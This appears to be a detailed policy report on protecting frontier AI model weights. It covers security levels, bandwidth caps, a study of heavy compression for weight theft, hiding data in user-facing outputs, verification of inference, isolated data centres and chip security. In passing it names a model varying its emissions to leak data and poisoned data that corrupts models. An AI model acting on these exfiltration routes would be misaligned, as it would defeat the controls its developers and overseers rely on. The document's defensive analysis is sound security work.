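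If the developer cared only about its lead, even a small slowdown could outweigh the benefit of SL5. For a rough calculation, suppose the developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and a theft would wipe out that lead. At the earlier monthly risks of 2 percent without SL5 and 0.5 percent with it, SL5 lowers the chance of a theft over a year from 22 to 6 percent. Multiplying that difference of about 16 percentage points by four months gives an average saving of 0.6 months of lead. A slowdown of just over 5 percent would lose the same amount, since 5 percent of 12 months is 0.6 months. With a lead of seven months, the break-even slowdown is about 9 percent.

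These figures are illustrative, but they show why a company might rationally refuse SL5 even if it worked as designed. They also omit most of the reasons for wanting it. A stolen model could help a hostile state attack hospitals or power grids, a harm that isn't captured by measuring the developer's lead. Sabotage would reduce that lead, so protection against it would add to the benefit. If a model speeds up research, its theft gives away more, but each week of slower work also loses more progress.

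The effect on speed depends on what a company chooses to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because guarding ideas means restricting conversations, documents and people. They suggest that a company could reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. The company would then avoid most of the restrictions in the lower half of the table, but accept that a capable state could probably learn its methods.

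Limiting the strictest security to the weights also removes much of the objection about openness. Researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and an early version of the method that uses human feedback to make those models helpful, and other developers built on both. A company can keep publishing such work while it locks up its weights. If it must also protect its insights at ISL4, outside scientists lose access to its methods, and its own staff need approval before they write about their work. RAND takes no position on which insights developers should share and calls the question highly contested.

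Defences on this scale make concentrated control hard to avoid. If the strongest models run only inside isolated networks, a few companies and the governments that help protect them will have abilities that nobody else can use or examine. Critics worry that managers or officials could then misuse a model with little chance of discovery, which may be a greater danger than theft by a foreign state. The argument is about incentives and institutions, and neither side has measurements to support its view. Leaving the weights easy to steal is a poor remedy, though, because a state that steals them in secret gives the public no access and answers to nobody outside its own government.

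Some security measures can restrain the people in charge as well as outsiders. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights also applies to an executive who wants a private copy, provided the approver is free to refuse. Dividing information into compartments has the opposite effect, because fewer employees know enough to notice misuse. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but whistleblowers can report only what they are allowed to see. A developer could let independent inspectors move between compartments, but each inspector would then know enough to be worth recruiting as a spy.

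## Limiting how fast data can leave

Isolated buildings and compartments slow researchers down. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights might slow them down much less, because the weights are far larger than the model's output. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, while ten pages of its output take up about 30 kilobytes. A connection just fast enough for the output could take months or years to carry the weights, so an attacker who got past every login and approval would still have to wait.

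The length of the wait follows from a short formula:

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × bandwidth)

Bandwidth is the amount of data that can leave each second, and the compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. At 1 megabyte a second, stealing 2 terabytes takes about 23 days. With a compression factor of ten, it takes about 2.3 days.

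This delay helps only if someone is looking for the intruder. With an assumed 5 percent chance of catching the thief on any given day, a 23-day theft succeeds 31 percent of the time (0.95^23), and a 2.3-day theft succeeds 89 percent of the time. Compressing the weights shortens the theft, so a company can't set a useful cap without knowing how far a thief can compress them.

### How small a thief can make the weights

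Developers often compress a model to a half or a quarter of its original size so that it costs less to run. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work well and run fast. A thief can compress it more to get the file out, then use time and computing power to repair the damage with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measures how much smaller the file can get this way.

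They compressed two open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, then trained the results on a limited amount of text. The table gives the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. The last column is for AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that have to run efficiently.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | Score after repair | Score with AQLM |
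|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when its file shrank 14-fold (the paper calls this 16-fold). The repair training used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training text. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the abilities must have come from the compressed file.

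The larger model did much worse, losing 9 points when compressed to a seventh of its size and 22 points at an eleventh. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. At the two milder levels of compression, the new method was at best barely better than AQLM.

The exam probably makes the smaller model's result look better than it is. Brown and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted ordinary web text, and at 14-fold compression the typical probability that the smaller model gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. A thief who wants a model for long programming tasks may care more about such losses than about an exam score.

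The paper's abstract claims compression of up to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for the upper end is weak. It comes mainly from Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, which the researchers compressed up to 160-fold. They measured how close the restored weights were to the originals but did not run the restored model. On this measure, larger models tended to lose less, which is a reason to worry about frontier models, but the researchers tested none that large.

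The next table applies these sizes to a model with a trillion parameters. The last column rearranges the formula to give the cap at which the theft would take two years.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 1 MB a second | Cap for a two-year theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 23 days | 32 KB a second |
| 2.03 | 254 GB | 2.9 days | 4.0 KB a second |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 40 hours | 2.3 KB a second |
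| 0.58 | 73 GB | 20 hours | 1.1 KB a second |
| 0.1 (weight error measured only) | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 0.2 KB a second |

A company that ignored compression would set its cap at 32 kilobytes a second and expect two years of protection. If a thief could shrink the weights 14-fold, the company would get less than eight weeks. The evidence for 14-fold compression comes from one small model, but a cautious company should probably plan for at least that much until someone tests much larger models.

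### Defences that change the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of altering the weights to hinder theft or make it easier to trace. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model so that its weights would resist compression. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. If the compressed file grew by the same percentage, a 40-hour theft would take at most 44 hours.

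Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can get round this by converting all the pieces to a common form. Brown and colleagues did this easily for one layer of a model, but found it much harder to recover a whole model this way. The defence may therefore slow a thief down, but it isn't reliable on its own.

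They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second on one chip, and they could still read it without errors after some further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately, and heavy compression might also damage it. A watermark does not prevent theft, and it helps the owner only if they can inspect the stolen copy. A state can avoid that by running the model in secret.

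### Caps in software

Anthropic called the limits on outgoing data in its May 2025 ASL-3 protections more experimental than its other new controls, most of which followed established practice. It expected to get the rate low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. The work had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to intruders.

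The limits have stayed in place, but it is hard to tell how much they have tightened. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable security controls and said they made the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, but did not say they made it infeasible. According to the outside commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's next report still included them but redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic also said in that report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its weights from states with new chains of zero-days. Its October 2026 roadmap, which also has redactions, does not mention the limits.

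Anthropic's public descriptions of its bandwidth control don't include a rate, so outsiders cannot put one into the formula. Limits of 1 megabyte a second and 1 gigabyte a second are both bandwidth controls, but at 1 gigabyte a second, 2 terabytes could leave in 33 minutes.

An attacker who takes over the machine that enforces a software limit, or its administrator's account, may be able to raise the limit, however low it was set. Staff will also want exceptions, because the cap slows the company's own transfers too. At 1 megabyte a second, copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint to another site would take the company 23 days. If it opens a faster route for such copies, an attacker will look for that route.

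Even so, a software cap makes theft harder for an attacker who can access the weights but does not control the network. It also makes unusual traffic easier to notice. Both effects help against criminal groups and some insiders.

### A cap in hardware

Control SC-7(10) of the SL5 standard requires a hardware limit on the data that leaves each isolated weight enclave, so an intruder can't raise the limit by changing a software setting. Thiergart and colleagues adapted it from a NIST control called "Prevent Exfiltration". The standard also calls for monitoring, including checks for hidden data, but the hardware limit must hold even if the monitoring fails and nobody notices the theft. Under the NIST text, companies should also test whether they can get data out, at intervals they choose.

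Under the standard, each company sets its own limit, low enough that stealing its model would take its attackers unacceptably long. At 14-fold compression, a cap of 2.3 kilobytes a second, or 197 megabytes a day, protects a trillion-parameter model for two years. This is enough for about 6,600 people who each read ten pages of output a day. A company that needs only seven months of protection, the time an open model took to catch up in the earlier example, can allow more than three times as much.

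These limits assume that every byte leaving the enclave is stolen data. In practice, ordinary work would use part of the capacity, and a careful thief could use only some of it. The calculation therefore probably overstates how fast a thief could steal data, and a last line of defence should err in that direction.

A few thousand staff reading a model's answers could work within such a cap. AI systems that do research are a bigger problem, because they write far more than people read. As an illustration, 10,000 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 2.3 megabytes a second, roughly a thousand times the two-year limit. A company close to automating its research would therefore have to keep almost everything its models write inside the enclave.

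Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the bandwidth needed out of the enclave. A company can remove the model's written-out reasoning and send only the conclusion, or combine many results into one. It can put a system that needs large amounts of data inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary. The strongest model can also send out a short experiment plan for less capable models elsewhere on the protected network to carry out. These methods also affect what researchers can see and where they can work. Removing the reasoning, for example, could make it harder to find out why a model did something strange, unless staff can examine the full record inside the enclave.

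### Models that serve the public

For a popular public service, the weights are not much larger than the output it must send to users. The standard requires other controls in such cases. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes daily. Under a cap loose enough for this traffic, a thief who could use the whole allowance could take a 2-terabyte model in 16 hours, even without compressing it.

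A thief can't use all of it, because the company can inspect outgoing traffic and block whatever doesn't look like an answer to a user. The thief then has to hide the stolen data in ordinary answers and receive them through accounts that look genuine. Brown and colleagues modelled such a theft for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed the thief controls 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of users, and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. The table shows how long the theft would take under their assumptions.

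| What the average user receives each day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output affects the time a theft takes more than compression does. Video needs so much bandwidth that the weights are small by comparison. In the paper's model, that time also barely affects the chance of success unless detection is good. At the assumed 0.1 percent daily chance of detection, even the 188-day theft succeeds 83 percent of the time.

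The estimate is rough. Few thieves could run 200,000 convincing accounts, and the experiments don't show that a model stays useful after 32-fold compression. The calculation also leaves out that sending more data may make detection more likely, and that staff might notice the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the servers holding the language model send out only its core output, over a strictly limited link, and that separate servers turn that output into speech, images or video. This moves a voice service from the third row of the table back towards the first. The weights of the image and video models would still need their own protection.

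*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes another remedy, which is to check the model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each token using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model and seed can work out which token should have come next. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process the finished answer all at once. A thief who hides data in the answer has to change some of its tokens, and the check can find the changes. Honest servers also differ slightly because of rounding in their calculations, so a thief can still hide a small amount of data among those differences.

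On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief also compressed the weights 14-fold, 200 days would shrink to about two weeks, so any estimate of theft time has to account for both the check and compression. The check fails if an attacker takes over the servers that run it, and it doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

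This defence is close to practical use. By October 2026, Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has not published how much data a thief could still hide.

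### Other ways round a cap

A company has to count the data leaving every site that holds a copy of the weights and limit the total, because an attacker can get around a limit on each server by stealing from many at once. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second per server, the attacker could take 2 terabytes in 200 seconds. Limiting the total gets harder as the company grows. According to the August commentary, Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing capacity from several providers whose security is uneven. Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps, since each extra copy needs its own limit.

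Data carried out on a storage device bypasses the cap. A courier who takes three hours to deliver a 2-terabyte drive moves data at an average of 185 megabytes a second, and the file compressed 14-fold would fit on a memory card. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has no physical access. The SL5 standard can't rely on that assumption, because transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted drives. Someone has to carry those drives in and out of the enclave, so the cap is only as strong as the encryption, the searches at the door and the people who handle the drives.

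A cap on outbound data protects weights much better than it protects ideas. At 2.3 kilobytes a second, a page describing a new training method can leave in just over a second.

The difference in size may also shrink. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with 100 billion parameters, its compressed weights would take up about 14 gigabytes and could leave in four hours at 1 megabyte a second. Models that reason at length and work without supervision also produce more output. A company would then need a lower cap to protect the smaller weights, while its researchers would want a higher one to handle the extra output. If frontier models keep growing instead, their weights will take longer to leave under the same cap.

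### What a company can add late

A company can use software to cap how fast data leaves its existing systems within months. Much of the work is finding out which data leaves and why, which is useful to know even if the first limit is loose. The company can add traffic checks and separate the voice and image servers later, although the separation is easier when it is already redesigning the service.

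The device that enforces a hardware cap may not be especially expensive or slow to install, but the company also has to arrange its work so that a slow connection is enough. Training, fine-tuning and any experiment that uses the weights have to run inside the capped site, which needs enough chips, storage and electrical power for all of them. A company could probably add the cap late at a small site that runs a finished model and sends out only text. At a site where it trains its best models, the cap affects where the machines go, which software runs beside them and how researchers get their results, so the company should choose the limit before it finalizes the building plans.

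## Buildings and isolated networks

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if a thief has no other way to get them out of the site. The SL5 standard includes a series of barriers meant to block the other ways, from the fence to the racks that hold the chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add these capabilities at short notice, but they don't say which barriers cause the delay. The table lists the barriers from the outside in, and its last column is an inference from what each one involves.

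| Barrier | Attack it mainly stops | Adding it to a finished data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards and controlled areas | Break-ins; listening equipment close to the walls | Easy if the site has enough land |
| Sealed, alarmed rooms (red zones) | Secret entry and eavesdropping | Feasible for a room, hard for a large hall |
| Radio shielding and filtered power | Reading secrets from electromagnetic signals or power use | Hard, because pipes and cables already cross the walls |
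| Entry vestibules | Following an authorised person through a door | Easy |
| Shielded racks | Picking up signals from inside the building | Feasible when the company replaces its machines |
| Air-gapped network | Hacking over the internet | Quick to disconnect, slow to prepare for |
| Weight enclaves | Unapproved code copying the weights | Depends on the layout and the software |
| Armoured, alarmed cabling | Tapping a cable between buildings | Feasible over short distances |
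| Two encryptors on each link | Reading traffic between sites through a flaw in one maker's device | Easy |

### The building

A red zone is any area where people or machines handle information that needs SL5 protection. A black zone has no network path to that information. One building can contain both. Red zones must meet parts of ICD 705, the US directive on building rooms for secret intelligence, known as SCIFs. A company worried only about theft of its weights and encryption keys may need to meet fewer of these requirements than one also worried about sabotage or theft of its methods.

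The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form one continuous barrier that also muffles sound. The zone has no windows unless safety rules require them, and pipes, ducts and cables must pass through the barrier without leaving a gap. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in an approved container and the room is empty, and within five minutes if the material is not locked away. The weights in a running server are never locked away, so the five-minute rule would presumably apply, and a remote site would need its own guards.

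Builders often convert ordinary offices into SCIFs, so ICD 705 alone does not require a new building. A data hall is harder to convert because it needs far more power and cooling than an office. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that any rack drawing more than 100 kilowatts requires liquid cooling, and that older data centres cannot run such racks without rebuilding. A company that has to rebuild anyway could add the sealed walls at the same time, but one that has just finished a modern hall would have to work around its new pipes and cables.

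Radio shielding has the same problem. The TEMPEST standards describe how to contain the electromagnetic signals that equipment emits. In a red zone, this means metal shielding around the perimeter, separate power equipment so that nobody can infer activity from the supply line, and no wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to design these measures into the structure as far as possible.

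Inside the shielded area, systems that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks. These must weaken signals by 100 decibels at every frequency from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. In open space, a signal picked up 10 metres from a shielded rack would be as faint as one picked up 1,000 kilometres from an unshielded rack. Each rack needs openings for power, data and coolant, and these can leak signals unless they are much narrower than the wavelength, which is 3 centimetres at 10 gigahertz.

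The second layer guards against someone already in the building and against a model that varies its own emissions to send a message. It could be expensive. A standard cabinet holds 32 AI chips, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end chips, and a site with that many would need about 14,700 shielded enclosures.

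Some of this shielding may be unnecessary. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, but notes that secret designs make the hardware hard for independent researchers to study. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a weaker specification would be enough. A company could measure the emissions of a few racks before ordering thousands of enclosures, and install the enclosures when it next replaces its chips, but shielding in the walls is harder to postpone.

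Vestibules are much simpler. A person enters a small space between two doors that cannot open at the same time and must prove their identity before going on, while sensors check that nobody else has entered with them. The standard requires a vestibule at every entrance and exit of a red zone. Nobody may be in a red zone alone, and arranging the clearances people need to enter without an escort will take longer than installing the doors.

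All these barriers work only if the building itself has not been compromised. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. The new American embassy in Moscow is the best-known example of the damage this can do. Construction began in 1979 and stopped in 1985, after the Americans found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure. American crews later replaced the top floors, and the embassy opened in 2000. A data centre in a friendly country is a much less exposed target, but a company that converts an existing building will know less about who built it than a company that supervises construction from the start.

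### How long secure sites take to build

Neither the standard nor Nevo's proposal includes a construction schedule, so the best guide is how long comparable buildings have taken. xAI said that its first data centre in Memphis, built in a former factory in 2024, took 122 days and started with 100,000 chips. The NSA's data centre in Utah took more than three years, from January 2011 to May 2014, although at about 65 megawatts it is small compared with AI data centres. Repeated electrical faults caused part of the delay, so security does not explain the whole difference. Still, the Utah construction time is close to the 36 months assumed in the earlier calculations of exposure, which suggests that the assumption was not excessive.

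Permits can add to this. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, some American states and localities are imposing moratoriums on new data centres. That is a reason to convert existing sites, but conversion also costs money if the machines have to stop. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs $500 million for a 100-megawatt site. If a closure costs as much as an equally long delay, a six-month closure of a site the size of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus in Texas, which draws about 295 megawatts, would cost around $740 million before any building work.

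After construction, someone has to certify that the site meets the rules. A government official accredits an ordinary SCIF, but under the SL5 standard the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the site. The company wouldn't have to wait for a government inspector, but the certification would be much less independent, because the certifying manager works for a company that loses money every week the site stands idle. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private certification gives meaningful assurance.

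### The isolated network

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network, but it can link several data centres and offices, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Thiergart gave part of the reason in her 2025 talk *Security*, saying it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert because "none of them want to do that." Engineers can stay in the city if offices are linked, but each office becomes a red zone, where researchers would work without phones, cameras, microphones or video calls, and almost always without windows.

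A company can disconnect a finished data centre from the internet in a day, but it then has to replace everything its staff and software relied on from outside, such as program updates, login services and cloud tools. Replacing these is mostly software work that a company can begin years before it has a secure building, as Anthropic has done with its prototypes of isolated workflows.

An isolated network still needs new data, which the standard requires the company to receive in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens the data for content designed to corrupt or take control of a model, and people review what it flags. The screening has to be very good because the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a large language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is, according to research cited by Help Net Security. Thiergart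 and colleagues concede that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A company can easily add a staging area to an existing site, but better screening depends on research that may not succeed.

Weight enclaves are smaller networks within the SL5 network. They contain every system that uses the weights directly, including those for training, fine-tuning, answering requests and examining a model's internal workings. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run, so an intruder who gets a program into the enclave still can't start it. Researchers also can't code interactively by typing a command, looking at the result and trying another. If finding a fault takes ten small changes and each needs two hours for testing and approval, the researcher waits 20 hours.

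The standard reduces this burden by moving as much work as possible outside the enclave. A model inside might write the code for an experiment and send it out. A confined machine elsewhere on the SL5 network, with few privileges, would run the code without the full human review and return the result. This works for an experiment that trains a small new model, but not for one that has to change or inspect the protected model. Experiments on the protected model are often the most important for making it better or safer.

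Whether a company can put an enclave at an existing site depends partly on how far the enclave has to be from other machines. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether it needs its own racks, room or building. A company could fence off racks in a hall it already has, but a separate building would require construction.

Equipment at the edge of a network is the easiest part to add late. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), Cankaya estimated that taps to copy traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Copying the traffic between the chips would be much harder. These taps are meant to verify how a data centre is used, but encryptors and bandwidth caps also sit at the edge, where there is much less traffic than between the chips.

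Each link between SL5 sites needs at least two encryptors from different companies, connected in series. The second encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who can break one device still sees only data encrypted by the other. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of knowing of a hidden flaw in each device, and these chances were independent, the chance of knowing of flaws in both would be 1 percent. They might not be independent if both makers bought the same component.

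Both encryptors must meet a high level of the US government's standard for commercial devices. Government contractors can get stronger encryptors certified by the NSA, and it is an open question whether commercial ones are good enough against the strongest states. If an encryptor fails, the link should stop rather than send unprotected data, so the sites need spare equipment to avoid losing the connection whenever one device breaks.

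Traffic that leaves a weight enclave's red zone must travel through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. A company can protect a cable between two neighbouring buildings this way, but hardly one between two cities.

### Training a model in one place

Nobody has worked out how to train one model across several sites under these rules. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, with no direct network link to any other enclave, and the sites would have to exchange far more data than the bandwidth cap allows.

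At each training step, groups of chips process different batches of data, and each group calculates how every weight should change. They combine these corrections, called gradients, before the next step. In the simplest arrangement there is one correction for each weight, so a model with a trillion parameters produces about 2 terabytes of corrections per step, as much data as the model itself. Assuming a step takes 20 seconds, the link has to carry 100 gigabytes a second. Any link that fast could carry a full copy of the weights out of the enclave in 20 seconds. At the two-year cap of 2.3 kilobytes a second, sending one set of corrections would take about 28 years.

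So the connection between the two enclaves would have to be fast enough for training while still preventing a thief from copying the weights out quickly. Better encryption stops someone on the line from reading the data, but an intruder inside the enclave could still try to redirect the traffic. A company might prevent that with a link whose hardware can reach only the other enclave. The two enclaves would then in effect be one, with two perimeters to defend, and both would be only as secure as the weaker site.

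Thiergart and colleagues present the conflict as one of their main open questions. They are unsure whether even several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a state, and they say new evidence may change the requirement.

They speculate that reinforcement learning could offer a way around it, with couriers carrying the corrections between sites on encrypted drives once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can make on its own with a copy of the model. But the copies would drift apart during the day, and it is unclear how much this would harm the result.

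Ordinary training is harder to run when sites exchange data by courier. If each training step takes 20 seconds, a day contains 4,320 steps. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for about 500 steps before they combine their work, with little or no loss in quality. At 20 seconds a step, they would exchange data every 2.8 hours. With a daily exchange, the sites would train separately for almost nine times as long, and the original experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. DiLoCo makes the idea more plausible, but it does not show that a frontier developer could train this way.

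The restriction matters less if one site can hold more computing power. Project Rainier already draws an estimated 751 megawatts at a single location, and a company with a site that large could do a great deal of training there. A company with two equal sites could use only half its computing power for its largest training run, though it could use the second site for experiments or for running finished models. Putting several buildings on one campus and connecting them with armoured cables might also help, provided the final standard treats the campus as one facility.

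Requiring training to happen at a single site makes theft harder but sabotage easier, and SL5 is supposed to protect against both. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones on 1 March 2026, and that debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Sealed rooms and vestibules offer little protection against a drone. If a company carried encrypted checkpoints to a second site each day, an attack would destroy at most a day of training progress, but the company would still lose the computers.

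### One-way links for finished models

A finished model doesn't have this problem. Its weights no longer change, so copies at different sites have nothing to exchange, and the software around them can stay the same for months. RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure inference data centres takes advantage of this.

The design relies on data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has nothing that could send light back, so no change to the software can reverse the flow. This prevents the two-way exchange that hackers usually depend on, in which they send a command, read the reply and choose the next command.

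A model that answers questions needs links in both directions. One diode could carry requests into the site and a second could carry answers out. The outgoing link also needs a cap on data volume or a check on content, because a thief who had corrupted the system could hide pieces of the weights in the answers. One-way links also give the sender no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat data or add extra information that lets the receiver repair errors.

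RAND's design divides the system inside the site into strictly separate parts. For example, one part might receive requests, while another runs the model and a third checks the answers. Engineers would use formal verification to prove that the rules for passing messages between these parts work as specified. The rules at a few restricted connections can be short enough to prove, whereas proving this for an entire modern AI system would be hopeless. The design extends the same approach from the overall concept down to the circuits, and leaves out every feature the site does not need.

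Comer and Young reached a similar design in their exercise by treating the data centre as a factory, with materials going in, a fixed process and products coming out. Their version runs only intermittently, so it would suit analysts who can submit a large batch of documents and collect the results later, but not anyone who needs a real-time conversation.

| | SL5 standard | RAND's inference sites |
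|---|---|---|
| Main work | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Software | Changes often; only signed code near the weights | Fixed |
| Connections | Encrypted links between SL5 sites, none to the outside | One-way links |
| Data coming in | Training data, code and research material | Mainly users' requests |
| Data going out | Research results, within a bandwidth cap | Mainly answers |
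| Main unsolved problem | Training across sites | Turning the concept into a tested design |

The Task Force says that SL5 needs years of preparation, while RAND says that secure sites can be built now. Both can be right, because RAND has removed the hardest requirements. Its sites don't have to exchange gradients with other sites or support researchers who change the code every day. Also, "can be built now" means that work can start now, and even these sites would take time to finish.

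RAND and the standard may still disagree in part. RAND relies on proven technology, while the standard lists security gaps in current AI chips and leaves open whether suitable ones will arrive in time. RAND could argue that strict isolation and fixed software make up for weaker chips, since an attacker has fewer ways to reach them. That would be a reasonable approach for a small, closed site, but its success would not be certain. Components that each work well can fail in combination, and nobody has published a test of the whole design against a capable attacker. When RAND (2024) announced the earlier weight-security study, it said that some measures against the most capable states were not yet feasible. The newer claim is probably due largely to the narrower task, and does not show that SL5 as a whole has become feasible.

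Such sites already have a customer. US Cyber Command has set up a task force with the NSA to get commercial models running on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico. People who use those networks already work in secure rooms and expect restrictions, and they need to use a finished model more than to train one. They would also have a direct interest in whether the protection works.

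### Small sites first

Nevo's plan for secure facilities starts from the strongest part of RAND's design. He wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against a state's top-priority operations. He proposes testing the idea in small pilots, which would run models but not train them, before the government and industry build anything at full scale.

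A pilot can be very small compared with a training site. By the earlier estimate, a standard cabinet of 32 chips can hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Fifty cabinets would hold 50 copies and, if each used 100 kilowatts, draw 5 megawatts, which is less than 1 percent of Project Rainier's power. A government could plausibly fit a pilot of this size into a secure building it already has, provided it can supply the power and cooling. This would avoid much of the retrofit problem, because the building would already have thick walls, guards and vestibules.

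The pilots could also provide missing information about how long shielding and accreditation take, whether 100 decibels is necessary, and whether attack teams can get around the diodes. Nevo wants the pilots to train staff and do real work for government clients, so part of the money would pay for a useful service even if nobody built a full-scale site. IFP, the think tank that published his proposal, similarly recommended in 2026 trying out guidelines for protecting weights in a government facility. The mock data centres that Thiergart's team is developing with frontier companies could test what the government pilots leave out, such as how researchers work on an isolated network.

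A successful pilot would not be enough to justify a full-scale training site. It would show that a small building with fixed software can resist attack, but a training site has thousands more racks, many more staff and constantly changing software. If a company copied the pilot at a hundred times the size, its researchers might be unable to do their jobs even if the shielding worked.

The conflict over training at several sites needs a different test, which doesn't require a secure building. A developer could connect two ordinary data centres, allow them to exchange updates only once a day, and train a medium-sized model to measure how much this lowers quality and slows training. The developer would then know whether it can spread its training over several secure sites or has to find enough land and power for one very large site. The test would be most useful before the developer buys the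 land.

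## Chips and the hardware supply chain

Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, and the maker fixes the design at tapeout, when it sends the plans to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI companies to write the security features they need into their purchase contracts well before tapeout. Chips are the clearest case of a long-lead measure, because a company can still rebuild a wall or disconnect a network late, at extra cost.

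A server that runs a large model contains two kinds of processor. Accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do the model's arithmetic. An ordinary processor, the host, runs the operating system, fetches the weights from storage and controls the accelerators. In a standard server, the host can also read the accelerators' memory. The host runs so much complicated software that an attacker with a stock of zero-days has a good chance of taking it over. The SL5 standard calls for an accelerator that protects the weights even if an attacker takes over the host, taps the accelerator's cables or attacks the chip itself.

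### Following the weights through a chip

Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the way to the accelerator, but the accelerator must decrypt them to use them. The standard requires a security feature at each step.

1. The accelerator starts up. It contains a root of trust, a small protected circuit with a secret key that the maker put there in the factory. It accepts only firmware (built-in, low-level software) that the maker has signed, whatever the host tells it to load, and it records what it has loaded.
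2. The accelerator proves its identity and its firmware to the system that holds the weights. This is attestation. It signs the record with a protected key, and the other system checks the signature before it sends anything. The host only passes the message on and can't forge it.
3. The encrypted weights arrive through the host, which doesn't have the key. The accelerator first blocks the host from the memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts the weights. The accelerator itself has to control this memory isolation, because an attacker who controlled the host could otherwise remove it.
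4. The accelerator checks the signature on every program before running it, including the small ones that make up a larger job.
5. It calculates with unencrypted weights. An attacker with the right equipment could try to read them from the chip or its memory, so the standard requires tamper protection, which detects such an attempt and may erase the secrets.
6. A large model needs many accelerators, which constantly exchange data. Each one checks the others' identity without relying on the host, and encrypts everything it sends them.
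7. The accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the host back into that part of its memory.

A weakness in one feature can make the others ineffective. For example, an attacker who could replace the firmware could switch off the isolation, attestation and encryption.

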